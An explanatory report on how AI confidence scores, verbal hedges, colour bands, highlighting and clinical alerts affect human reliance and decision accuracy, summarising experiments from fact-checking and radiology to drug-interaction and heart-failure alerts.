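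On eight puzzles, the AI's confidence label was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. Seeing the AI's answer and label raised participants' accuracy on these puzzles by 20 percentage points. On seven puzzles the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The other five puzzles had medium confidence labels.

The study also measured overconfidence and underconfidence separately by comparing how often people had harmful and helpful responses to the advice. In the table below, a value above 1 means the harmful response was more common.

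| Stated confidence | Giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | Keeping a wrong answer when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

Wrong advice did the most harm when it was labeled "high" confidence, but even then people who had started with the right answer usually kept it. When the AI was right but its label was "low", people who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it, so underconfidence wasted much good advice. The puzzles were so hard that participants started with few right answers and many wrong ones. Overconfidence would probably cause a larger share of the harm among experts who are usually right on their own, because they would have more right answers to lose.

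Participants rated highly confident advice as more useful than slightly confident advice (2.48 versus 1.87 on a four-point scale). They gave nearly the same ratings to confidence labels that fitted the answers (2.21) and labels that were backwards (2.09), so operators' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a confidence signal works.

Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so some of the difference between 20 points and 2 may come from the puzzles themselves. The experiment also had no group without labels, so it cannot show whether good labels are better than none. It is still good evidence that misleading labels remove most of the benefit of advice.

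In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), correcting a neural network's moderately miscalibrated probabilities had no visible effect on people's trust in the system or on how closely their decisions followed its predictions. In the study, 150 online workers rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, given a forecast probability of rain, and another 175 decided whether to approve loans, given a probability of repayment. Some people saw the network's raw probabilities, which were off by an average of 9 percentage points for rain and 6 for loans. Others saw recalibrated versions that were off by less than 1 point.

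This result is compatible with the harm that Li and colleagues found, because Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between predictions and decisions, not how good the decisions were. If every forecast were ten points too high, people might cancel too many picnics, but they would still cancel more on days with higher forecasts. The correlation could therefore stay the same while the decisions got worse.

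Nizri and colleagues did strengthen the correlation by exaggerating the recalibrated probabilities. People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher, so the researchers adjusted the displayed numbers to compensate. For example, if people react to "90%" as though it meant 80%, the system would show "90%" when the true figure was 80%. But operators who use a system every day may learn that its "90%" answers are right only 80% of the time and start discounting them. Fregosi and colleagues also warn that deliberately distorted confidence could make people follow wrong advice or reject good advice in high-stakes work.

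### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Fregosi and colleagues call a label "calibrated" when it fits a single answer, but their experiment varied whether the labels separated right answers from wrong ones. Calibration alone does not ensure this separation, as in the earlier example of an AI that shows "70%" beside every answer. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, developers can often correct calibration after training by adjusting the model's scores, but improving separation typically requires changing the model's design or training.

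One measure of separation is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 50% for a useless score and 100% for a perfect one. In *Beyond Accuracy*, 110 people watched three-second animations of coloured dots and named the most common of four colours. They saw an AI's answer and score, could revise their own answer, and learned which colour was correct. Each of five groups had a different AI.

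| AI's accuracy | Separation | People's accuracy alone | People's accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

The first four AIs were equally accurate and presented their scores in the same way, so the difference between 67% and 78% is strong evidence that an informative score can improve decisions. But the benefit depended on the quality of the score. With a separation of 76%, people's final accuracy was only 2 points higher than with a useless score.

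The AI in the last row could help people more than the one in the first, despite being less accurate, because its scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones. With the first AI, a person who is right 57% of the time alone can do no better over 100 cases than follow every answer and get 66 right, since the scores don't indicate which answers to doubt. With the last AI, the same person can accept its 55 right answers and use their own judgment on the other 45. If they are right on 57% of those, they get about 26 more right, for a total of 81. The participants came close to both totals.

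This advantage would shrink if the person and the AI tended to get the same cases wrong. If the person were right on only 30% of the cases that the last AI gets wrong, the total would be about 69, barely more than the 66 from following the first AI. For someone who can only guess, following the AI is always the best policy, so separation has no value unless a low score can prompt them to order another test or ask a colleague.

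### Less effort when the AI is confident

A confidence score can also affect how much work people do before they decide. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this in a fact-checking experiment, which they revised and extended in August 2026. They asked 1,501 American adults to judge 30 statements each, taken from Wikipedia and sometimes altered to be false. Participants earned more for accurate judgments and could search the web. They also saw a calibrated probability that the statement was true, obtained from GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment was run in 2024. This number gave both the AI's answer and its confidence, since 95% meant it was confident the statement was true, 5% meant it was confident the statement was false, and 50% meant it was uncertain.

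Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%. Checking less is reasonable when the answer is almost certain, but people may then miss the confident predictions that are wrong. The loss of accuracy in this experiment was small. The researchers estimate that seeing the AI's probability made participants' own evidence about 2.7 percentage points less accurate on statements the AI rated as probably false, and hardly affected it on the rest.

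Participants lost more accuracy by overruling the AI. When the AI gave a probability above 69% or below 33%, they would have been more accurate if they had always followed it. When it gave 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so their own research was useful.

The main reason was participants' overconfidence in their own judgment rather than distrust of the AI. Of the statements participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight participants gave to the AI would raise it by only 0.1. When the AI was confident, participants did less research and still trusted their own conclusions too much.

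### Should the AI decide alone when it is confident?

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, to maximise accuracy, the AI should decide alone when it is confident. They tested this with new participants, who each judged 40 statements under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
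| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without the AI | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

Seeing the AI's probability made people more accurate than working without AI, but this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the confidence and how much from the AI's answer. People were still slightly less accurate than the AI alone. Results were best when the AI decided a little over half of the statements and people decided the rest. Showing people the AI's probability for their share of the statements made no significant difference.

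The researchers also estimated the effect of using a better AI, GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web search, it classified 86.4% of 5,000 statements correctly. Accuracy would rise only to 86.7% if people decided the 13.9% of statements on which they were likely to outperform the model, and would fall to 83.0% if they decided every statement after seeing its probability. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The model's true accuracy may be higher, because 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

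One objection to applying the experiment to high-stakes work is that it treats every error as equally bad. Its cut-offs let the AI decide at a probability of 70%, when it is wrong in three cases out of ten. In the 1,000-case example, where a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, someone should act whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 2%, so it would be reckless to let an AI clear cases with a 30% chance of danger. Agarwal and colleagues' method can accommodate other goals, but a hospital would need its own data on how well its staff decide at each probability.

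Another objection is that an AI's confidence stays calibrated only while new cases resemble the old ones. Designers can recalibrate the AI if its cases change slowly, but a new scanner or a new kind of battlefield decoy could make many confident predictions wrong at once. If nobody examines the confident cases, these errors may go unnoticed for a long time. Agarwal and colleagues also accept that society may prefer people to make some final decisions, whatever the effect on accuracy.

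These are good reasons to keep a human check, but only if the check works. A reviewer who hurries through the confident cases and overrules the AI mostly when it is right adds errors while making the system look safer. Alternatively, people could judge a random sample of the confident cases without seeing the AI's answers. That could reveal a new kind of error without a cursory review of every case.

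### Radiologists and uncertain predictions

The evidence from professionals is less favourable to showing AI predictions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's probability that each condition was present and sometimes without. The study used the majority view of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

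The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists used it, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by about 18%, but on average their diagnoses were no better than without it.

This average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. Extra information would not make someone who used it correctly less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's predictions with their own views incorrectly.

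Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and a faint shadow raises a radiologist's estimate to 40%. The AI detects the same shadow and also reports 40%. The estimate should stay at 40% because the AI has added no new evidence. A radiologist who treated the AI's prediction as independent would count the shadow twice and arrive at 80%. Giving the AI less weight would reduce this error but not remove it.

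The researchers conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. A designer might therefore hide uncertain predictions. But the radiologists saw only the probability, and a plain statement that the prediction was uncertain might have misled them less.

Uncertain predictions did not cause the same problem in the fact-checking experiment, perhaps because people had evidence that GPT-4o lacked. They could search the web and GPT-4o could not, and their own assessments were only weakly correlated with its predictions. Radiologists also have some evidence that the AI lacks, and giving them the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used, did improve their diagnoses.

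### From online volunteers to professionals

The radiologists and the online fact-checkers both underused the AI's confident predictions. The radiologists did so mainly because they gave the AI too little weight. The fact-checkers gave the AI roughly the right weight but relied too much on their own judgment. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* suggests that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. If so, a display that made the AI's confidence more persuasive might help radiologists more than amateurs.

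The fact-checkers worked faster when the AI was confident, whereas AI predictions slowed the radiologists by about 4% overall. The 40% reduction in time is therefore a poor estimate of the effect in a hospital, where a radiologist may feel obliged to examine the whole image whatever the AI predicts.

Several of the online experiments also made confidence scores unusually easy to learn from. Zhang and colleagues chose equal numbers of cases from each level of confidence, so low scores were common, and participants learned the right answer after every case. Many real systems would rarely show low confidence, and a radiologist may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out. Professionals may therefore take much longer to discover that a score is too high or too low. Most of Li and colleagues' participants did not discover this even in a short, simple task.

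People accepted more advice when its stated confidence was high in experiments with census records, city photographs and logic puzzles, so this result is the most likely to hold in other settings. The size of any gain in accuracy is much less likely to hold, because it depends on how good the operators are and which cases they find hard. The radiology experiment is the closest to real practice. Its participants often work remotely on similar software, and they were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had first read the images. But it compared AI probabilities with no AI, so its results don't establish whether professionals decide better with an answer and a score than with the answer alone. The flight instructors' results suggest that they can, at least when the score changes from moment to moment and they have another response to try.

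## Experiments on numbers, words, colours and highlighting

A designer can show the same AI confidence estimate as "72%", "72 of 100 similar cases", "fairly sure", a yellow light or a point on a chart. In most experiments that compare such forms, people make similar decisions as long as each form gives them the same information. Their decisions differ more when a form removes information, as a colour band does, or adds some, as highlighting the doubtful part of an answer does.

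### Percentages and frequencies

Psychologists have long recommended frequencies, such as "7 of 10 similar cases", because many people find percentages hard to reason with. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested this advice on 50 people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer. Each person judged whether 15 photographs of moles showed cancer, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was correct on 12 of the 15. One group saw no confidence score, and the others saw a raw percentage, a calibrated percentage or a frequency.

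People who saw the frequency were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when the AI's confidence was high. In the other three groups, switching was not significantly related to the AI's confidence. The frequency also seemed to prevent false reassurance. When a participant and the AI made the same mistake, the participant's own confidence rose by 13 points with no score and by 10 points with the raw percentage, but fell by 2.5 points with the frequency.

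However, no format reduced overreliance. The table covers cases in which the participant started with the right answer and the AI was wrong.

| Display | Switched to the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No score | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Frequency | 12 of 21 (57%) |

These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect, but there is reason not to expect one, because a clearer format cannot correct a misleading score and may make it more persuasive. Two of the AI's three wrong answers had raw confidence scores of 94% and 82%, so even someone who understood the scores perfectly had reason to accept them. In the 94% case, the AI labelled a cancer benign after 86% of participants had identified it correctly on their own.

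The frequency display was also more complicated than "7 of 10". For a confidence of 72%, people read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar samples benign and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. This applies the same percentage twice, so a confidence of 90% would give a final count of 81 and 60% would give 36, widening a 30-point gap to 45. People may have responded to the larger gap rather than to the frequency format. They did not report understanding this display any better than the percentages.

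Other experiments suggest that people can use either format. Li and colleagues' participants adopted more advice when its stated percentage was higher, and Zhang and colleagues' workers did the same when its score out of ten was higher. Cao and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence that frequencies are better, because it had only about a dozen people in each group and used unusual wording.

### Charts, shades and names

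A much larger experiment found no benefit from more elaborate charts. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues asked 600 people to make 40 predictions each about strangers' incomes, credit or school results, with an AI's help. Half saw a single estimate of the AI's uncertainty, and half saw a range of estimates. Within each half, some saw a needle display and others saw a dotplot, which uses separate dots to show how the estimates are spread.

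Neither choice made a detectable difference to accuracy, speed or how well people's own confidence matched their accuracy. Both comparisons had about 300 people in each group, so a large effect would probably have been detected. But participants learned the right answer after every decision, so they could learn to use whichever display they had. Cao and colleagues gave no feedback, which may be one reason why format seemed to matter more in their experiment. Many operators also get little feedback, so a format that people understand immediately could matter more at work than it did in the experiment with feedback.

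Reyes, Batmaz and Kersten-Oertel (2025), in *Trusting AI*, appear to have found much larger differences. They showed 147 people scenes from three games, first with a plain prediction and then with a visual cue showing how uncertain the prediction was, and recorded how often people changed their move.

| Visual cue | Game | Possible answers | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Minesweeper | 2 | 11% |
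| Size of arrows | Pac-Man | 4 | 24% |
| Colour saturation | Penalty shoot-out | 6 | 56% |

Each cue appeared in only one game, so its effect cannot be separated from the game's. People changed their minds most often in the game with the most options, so the number of options alone could explain the ranking of the cues. Reyes and colleagues also measured whether people changed their decisions, not whether the new decisions were better. Their results therefore give designers little reason to prefer saturation to transparency.

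The name of a score may matter even less than its shape. In an experiment reported in *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), participants judged whether an AI had correctly answered a question about a picture. They could not see the picture, much like a blind person using an AI assistant. They read the AI's answer and explanation, and some also saw a score. One score measured whether the explanation described the picture accurately, another whether it ruled out other answers, and a third was the product of the two.

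The researchers then showed the same numbers under different names, including the general label "AI confidence", but accuracy and overreliance hardly changed. The content of the score mattered more than its name. Compared with an explanation alone, the combined score raised accuracy by 11 percentage points and reduced overreliance by 15.

All the names in the experiment described some kind of confidence in the AI's answer or explanation, and a higher number was always a reason to trust it more. The experiment did not test names that change the meaning of the number, such as calling a 59% risk of death "59% confidence", so it does not show that designers can name a score however they like.

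He and colleagues also replaced the numbers with written details. People did better when the text listed which visual details a second AI had confirmed and which it had not. They did worse when it listed other answers that the explanation might support. Written details can therefore be more useful than a number, depending on which details are given.

### Cutting a score into bands

Many interfaces replace a number with a few colours or labels. Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, instead showed both a colour and the exact confidence percentage for an AI that identified plants and animals. Green meant a confidence of 76% to 100%, yellow 51% to 75%, orange 26% to 50%, and red 25% or less.

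Suppose a designer kept these colours but removed the percentages. If the scores were well calibrated, four answers would look like this:

| Confidence | Colour the operator sees | Wrong answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | Yellow | 49 |
| 75% | Yellow | 25 |
| 76% | Green | 24 |
| 99% | Green | 1 |

An answer at 75% is yellow and one at 76% is green, although they are almost equally reliable. An operator who checks yellow answers and accepts green ones would check only the first. Yellow also covers answers at 51%, which are wrong about twice as often as those at 75%.

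A cut-off does no harm if it falls where the right action changes. For example, if a check is worthwhile whenever an answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, a single cut-off at 90% confidence is all the operator needs to decide whether to check. The green band in the table is much less useful because it combines answers at 76%, which need a check, with answers at 99%, which do not.

The right cut-off also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the 1,000-case example, the operator should act on any case with more than about a 2% chance of danger. A "low risk" label for everything below 10% would therefore cover both cases that need action and cases that do not. If a vendor sets the same bands for every customer, the bands will suit some customers badly.

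*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared numbers with bands. In the study, 104 people, about half of them students, answered customers' emails by choosing from eight prepared replies. An AI ranked the replies, and participants saw either a decimal score or a traffic light beside each one. Over ten emails, people chose the right reply 92% of the time with numbers and 91% with lights, and the two groups reported similar mental workloads.

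For two of the emails, the AI ranked the right reply second. The formats had opposite effects on these two:

| AI's first choice (wrong) | AI's second choice (right) | People correct with numbers | People correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, yellow | 0.24, red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| 0.57, yellow | 0.43, yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

When the right reply had a red light, some people probably took red to mean "wrong", although a score of 0.24 suggests about a one-in-four chance of being right. When both replies had yellow lights, people had to read the email to choose between them, whereas with numbers the AI's wrong choice still had the higher score.

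Hiding the gap between 0.57 and 0.43 helped here because the researchers had chosen a case in which the AI was wrong. With calibrated scores, a first choice at 0.57 would be right more often than a second choice at 0.43, so hiding the gap could also lead people away from a correct answer. Two emails are too few to show which effect would be larger over many cases. The groups also differed on an email that the AI had ranked correctly (96% with numbers and 80% with lights), and the researchers could not explain why, so some of the differences may come from the particular emails rather than the formats.

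Bands can also make people feel more certain. Reyes, Massoumi and colleagues (2026), in *Shades of Uncertainty*, showed 37 members of the public and 10 specialists an AI's forecasts of how patients' Alzheimer's disease would progress. A display with only two levels of uncertainty increased people's momentary confidence. Continuous shading helped them recognise the AI's limits but also made the AI seem more reliable. A doctor may wait years to learn whether such a forecast was right, so unjustified certainty could last a long time.

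### Confidence in an AI's wording

Chatbots often show no confidence score, so people judge a chatbot's reliability from how it writes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 people could do this. The participants read answers from three language models, the systems behind chatbots, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities, normally hidden from users, that the models had assigned to their own answers.

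The table shows how well each estimate separated right answers from wrong ones, where 50% is useless and 100% is perfect.

| Model and task | Model's hidden probability | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 78% | 59% |

The models' ordinary explanations gave readers little of the available information about which answers to doubt. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

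In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the answers. For GPT-3.5, the long answers had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. As intended, people trusted "not sure" answers least and "sure" answers most. But they also trusted longer answers more, even though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding an explanation to make an AI more transparent may therefore make its mistakes more convincing.

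The researchers had assigned the hedges without regard to the model's hidden probability. To estimate the effect of hedges that reflect this probability, they later selected the judgments in which the hedge happened to match it. In this subset, participants were much better at judging which answers were reliable. However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because most participants did not know enough about the subjects to improve on the AI. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, when participants rejected the AI's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right 39% of the time.

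*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested hedges in a task where people did have useful knowledge. The task was a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI tries to pick it out of 24 similar ones. The person knows which piece they mean but cannot see what the AI picked. In the study, 210 people watched recordings of such games and said whether they would accept each move or step in, for instance by asking the AI to explain. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

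| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus hedges when the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped a lot, even though it expressed no doubt, because people could compare it with the piece they had in mind. Like the box on a chest X-ray, it made the AI's output easier to check.

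Hedges on wrong moves helped even more, but the researchers placed them using the correct answers, which no working system would have. Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty are more realistic, but they did more harm than good. Compared with the description alone, they reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 7 percentage points and of right moves by 19, probably because the AI's stated uncertainty was no better than chance at identifying its mistakes on these moves.

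Such hedges would do more harm with a more accurate AI. If the AI were right about 90 of 100 moves and people accepted moves at the same rates, the uninformative hedges would lead them to question about 17 more right moves and catch fewer than one additional wrong move.

Without special instructions, the models in the study rarely expressed doubt. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%, and they used general hedges even less often. An operator who assumes that an unhedged answer is a confident one may therefore be wrong. When the researchers separately asked GPT-4.1 how likely each piece was to be the intended one, its average confidence in its choice was 55%, close to its 53% accuracy over the full set of games. The raw probabilities behind its choices averaged 97%. The stated confidence was better calibrated, but it was only about as good as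 the raw probabilities at separating right choices from wrong ones. Wording based on it would therefore make the AI sound less sure overall without making its mistakes much easier to identify.

### Marking the doubtful part

A single confidence score or hedge for a long answer does not help the reader find one serious error in an answer that is mostly right. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) studied this problem with shoppers in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. In their first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or an AI to compare pairs of cars and find which had more cargo space relative to its length. The AI tended to give the wrong cargo space for one car in the last pair because it confused the figures for folded and upright seats. People using the AI worked faster and did about as well as those using the search engine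 when the AI's information was reliable, but they relied too much on it when it was wrong.

In a second experiment, some people saw colours marking information in the AI's answers that might be wrong. They noticed errors much more often and made more accurate decisions, while most other measures stayed about the same. The colours showed shoppers which figure to look up, and a wrong figure for cargo space is easy to correct. A doubtful statement about a patient's prognosis might be much harder to check, even if it were just as easy to mark.

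Highlighting can also help when it shows the reasons for an answer rather than doubts about it. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that people overrelied on an AI less when it highlighted its explanation than when it wrote the explanation out, on both medium and hard tasks. They attribute the difference to how much effort each kind of explanation takes to understand. Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues, in *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration*, propose eight visual conventions for marking uncertainty in AI summaries, mainly for intelligence analysts.

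Many products instead carry a general disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes". Spatharioti and colleagues compared highlighting with no highlighting, so their experiment does not show whether a disclaimer would have worked as well. There is good reason to doubt it, because a disclaimer is the same for every answer and can make people more cautious without showing them where caution is needed. People whom Li and colleagues warned about an AI's overconfidence rejected more of its right advice as well as more of its wrong advice. The uninformative hedges in the puzzle game had a similar effect.

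The difference between a general disclaimer and highlighting is clearest when a reader has little time. Suppose an answer contains 20 statements, two of them wrong, and the reader can check four. A reader with only a general disclaimer to go on would choose four at random and find 0.4 errors on average. If the software highlighted four statements, including one of the errors, a reader who checked those four would find that error.

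The other error would then be among the 16 unmarked statements, where the reader might be less likely to look for it, as happened with the cancers that mammography software failed to mark. A short note saying that the software has not verified the unmarked statements might reduce this risk. It would also be more specific than a warning that AI can make mistakes.

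## Studies of alerts and risk scores in daily use

Studies of alerts in daily use include conditions that experiments often lack, but they seldom record whether each decision was right. The junior doctors in Scott and colleagues' prescribing experiment saw about ten blocking alerts each. A single intensive care bed can produce that many alarms in twenty minutes, and the same nurses hear them for years. The nurses can also often switch an alarm off, which few experiments allow.

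### How often alerts appear and how often staff dismiss them

*Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) collects findings on hospital alarms from earlier studies. A 12-day analysis at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore found an average of 350 alerts per bed per day, or one every four minutes. One intensive care unit averaged 771. Other studies estimated that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms were false or clinically insignificant. During one week in a children's intensive care unit, staff logged 2,176 alarms, and only 119 led to a change in treatment. In another study, intensive care nurses could identify only 9 to 14 of the 23 alarms on their unit.

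Wearable sensors now allow continuous monitoring on ordinary wards, where nurses usually check vital signs every four to six hours. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies of these devices. Of the 48 studies that examined alerting, 30 found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. False alerts interrupted nurses and added to their workload, and some staff ignored or disabled alarms. But 33 of the 39 studies of early detection reported a benefit, and some devices detected sepsis five to nine hours earlier. The same device can therefore detect more patients who are getting worse but also make nurses slower to respond to them.

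The figure of 30 out of 48 is a count of studies, not a measure of harm. Shaw and colleagues did not rate study quality, so a small survey counts as much as a large trial. More usefully, they found that hospitals with positive results had actively managed their alerts. Some averaged readings over a period or required an abnormal reading to persist before the alarm sounded. Such changes sometimes removed more than 90% of alerts and reduced fatigue, although waiting for a reading to persist also slightly delays true alerts.

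Doctors override most drug-interaction alerts from prescribing software. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts between 2019 and 2021, although the software classed every one as very severe. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts in 2020. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* cites override rates of up to 90% elsewhere, but notes that clinicians still tend to prefer alerts to looking up interactions themselves.

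### Why an override is not necessarily an error

An override means that the prescriber kept the order after seeing the alert. In the Saudi hospital, the most common reason for an override was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%), followed by a promise to adjust the dose as recommended (27%). In about 60% of overrides, then, physicians said they would follow the advice, so it would be wrong to count all of these as ignored warnings. However, some physicians may have picked whichever reason was quickest to click, and the alert log does not show whether they did the monitoring.

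Pharmacists at the teaching hospital reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of them. If the reviewed cases were typical, about 85 of every 100 alerts ended in an override that a pharmacist saw no need to correct. One pair of blood thinners caused half of all the alerts. The software also searched too wide a time window for interacting drugs and did not use patients' test results, such as heart rhythm measurements.

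In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The others were irrelevant or concerned a risk the doctor was already managing. Suppose two doctors each see 110 such alerts, 10 of which justify changing a prescription, and each doctor changes 10 prescriptions.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts overridden | 100 (91%) | 100 (91%) |
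| Necessary changes made | 10 | 0 |
| Necessary changes missed | 0 | 10 |
| Needless changes made | 0 | 10 |

Doctors A and B have the same override rate, even though A made no mistakes and B made 20. The rate also excludes dangerous prescriptions that triggered no alert. An override rate is better evidence about the alerts than about the doctors, because a rate near 90% suggests that most alerts did not fit the patient or came too late to be useful.

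A high rate can still hide serious mistakes. In the study of older patients, the justified alerts concerned problems the doctor had not acted on, for reasons the researchers did not know. To find such cases, a hospital needs someone to judge a sample of decisions, including those where the doctor accepted the alert.

### Pop-ups and passive alerts in hospitals

Few field studies change only an alert's prominence. Blecker and colleagues did, comparing pop-up and sidebar versions of their heart failure alert. In a usability test, 7 of 12 clinicians did not quickly notice the sidebar version, and 4 of those 7 had just used the pop-up. The researchers had to point it out to them.

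The team also compared the two versions in 958 hospital stays. Patients with even record numbers got one version and those with odd numbers got the other, which is close to random assignment.

| | Pop-up | Sidebar |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in which a clinician responded to an alert | 40.6% | 13.1% |
| Stays in which a clinician ordered the drug within 12 hours of an alert | 17.6% | 10.3% |
| Stays that ended with the patient on the drug or a similar one | 79.6% | 74.2% |

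The pop-up drew about three times as many responses, but the difference in treatment at discharge was only 5.4 percentage points, which was borderline significant (p = 0.05). Many of the clinicians who responded gave a reason why the patient should not take the drug, which could be a good decision.

The pop-up appeared a median of 14 times per stay, and clinicians responded to only 1.7% of its appearances. Getting one more patient onto the drug took about 19 hospital stays, or about 260 pop-ups at the median rate. The true number is probably higher, because a quarter of stays had 32 or more. A hospital that judged the two versions by how often clinicians dismissed them might have removed the pop-up, although it was probably the more effective version. The trial did not measure whether the pop-ups made clinicians less attentive to other alerts. It also had no group without an alert, so it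 cannot show how much effect the sidebar line had.

Clinicians' preferences depended partly on their jobs. A senior resident who reviewed every patient's checklist at the end of the day liked the sidebar, while a first-year resident who wrote most of the orders found the pop-up useful. Another clinician suggested keeping the alert in the sidebar and having it pop up only if nobody had opened it by the end of the day, but the team did not test this.

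Two other heart failure studies suggest that designers can improve an alert without making it more forceful. According to EHRIntelligence's *Clinical Decision Support EHR Alert Doubles Heart Failure Drug Prescriptions*, a banner in the patient's record increased prescribing more than a monthly email did. Doctors saw the banner where they were already working, while the email could arrive at a time unrelated to the patient they were seeing.

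*Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* compared a commercial alert with a redesigned one. Clinicians dismissed 72% of the commercial alerts outright and 38% of the redesigned ones. The 106 redesigned alerts led to 15 prescriptions, and the 59 commercial alerts led to none. The redesign changed several features at once, so the result does not show which one mattered.

### Alerts that are hard to refuse

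A trial at two Philadelphia hospitals tested an alert that came close to blocking a prescription. It appeared when a clinician ordered warfarin, a blood thinner, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. Brian Strom and his team assigned 1,981 clinicians to this "nearly hard stop" alert or to the hospitals' usual practice. They counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

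Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 near-blocking alerts (57%), compared with 20 of 148 in the other group (14%). However, the alert delayed needed treatment for four patients, two waiting for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. The university's review board stopped the trial after six months, although none of the four came to harm, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

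If the clinicians with the near-blocking alert had responded like the others, they would have dropped about 26 orders instead of 111. The alert therefore changed about 85 orders and delayed treatment for four patients, or about one delay for every 21 changes. Whether the benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many of the 85 changes prevented bleeding, which the trial did not measure. A low override rate is a poor goal, because an alert that nobody could override would have a rate of zero but might have delayed treatment for more patients.

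Web browsers use a milder form of the same technique. When a browser cannot confirm that a connection to a website is secure, it covers the page with a warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tried to make Google Chrome's warning easier to understand and more persuasive. They removed technical terms, made the "Back to safety" button stand out, and hid the link for continuing to the site behind a button labelled "Advanced".

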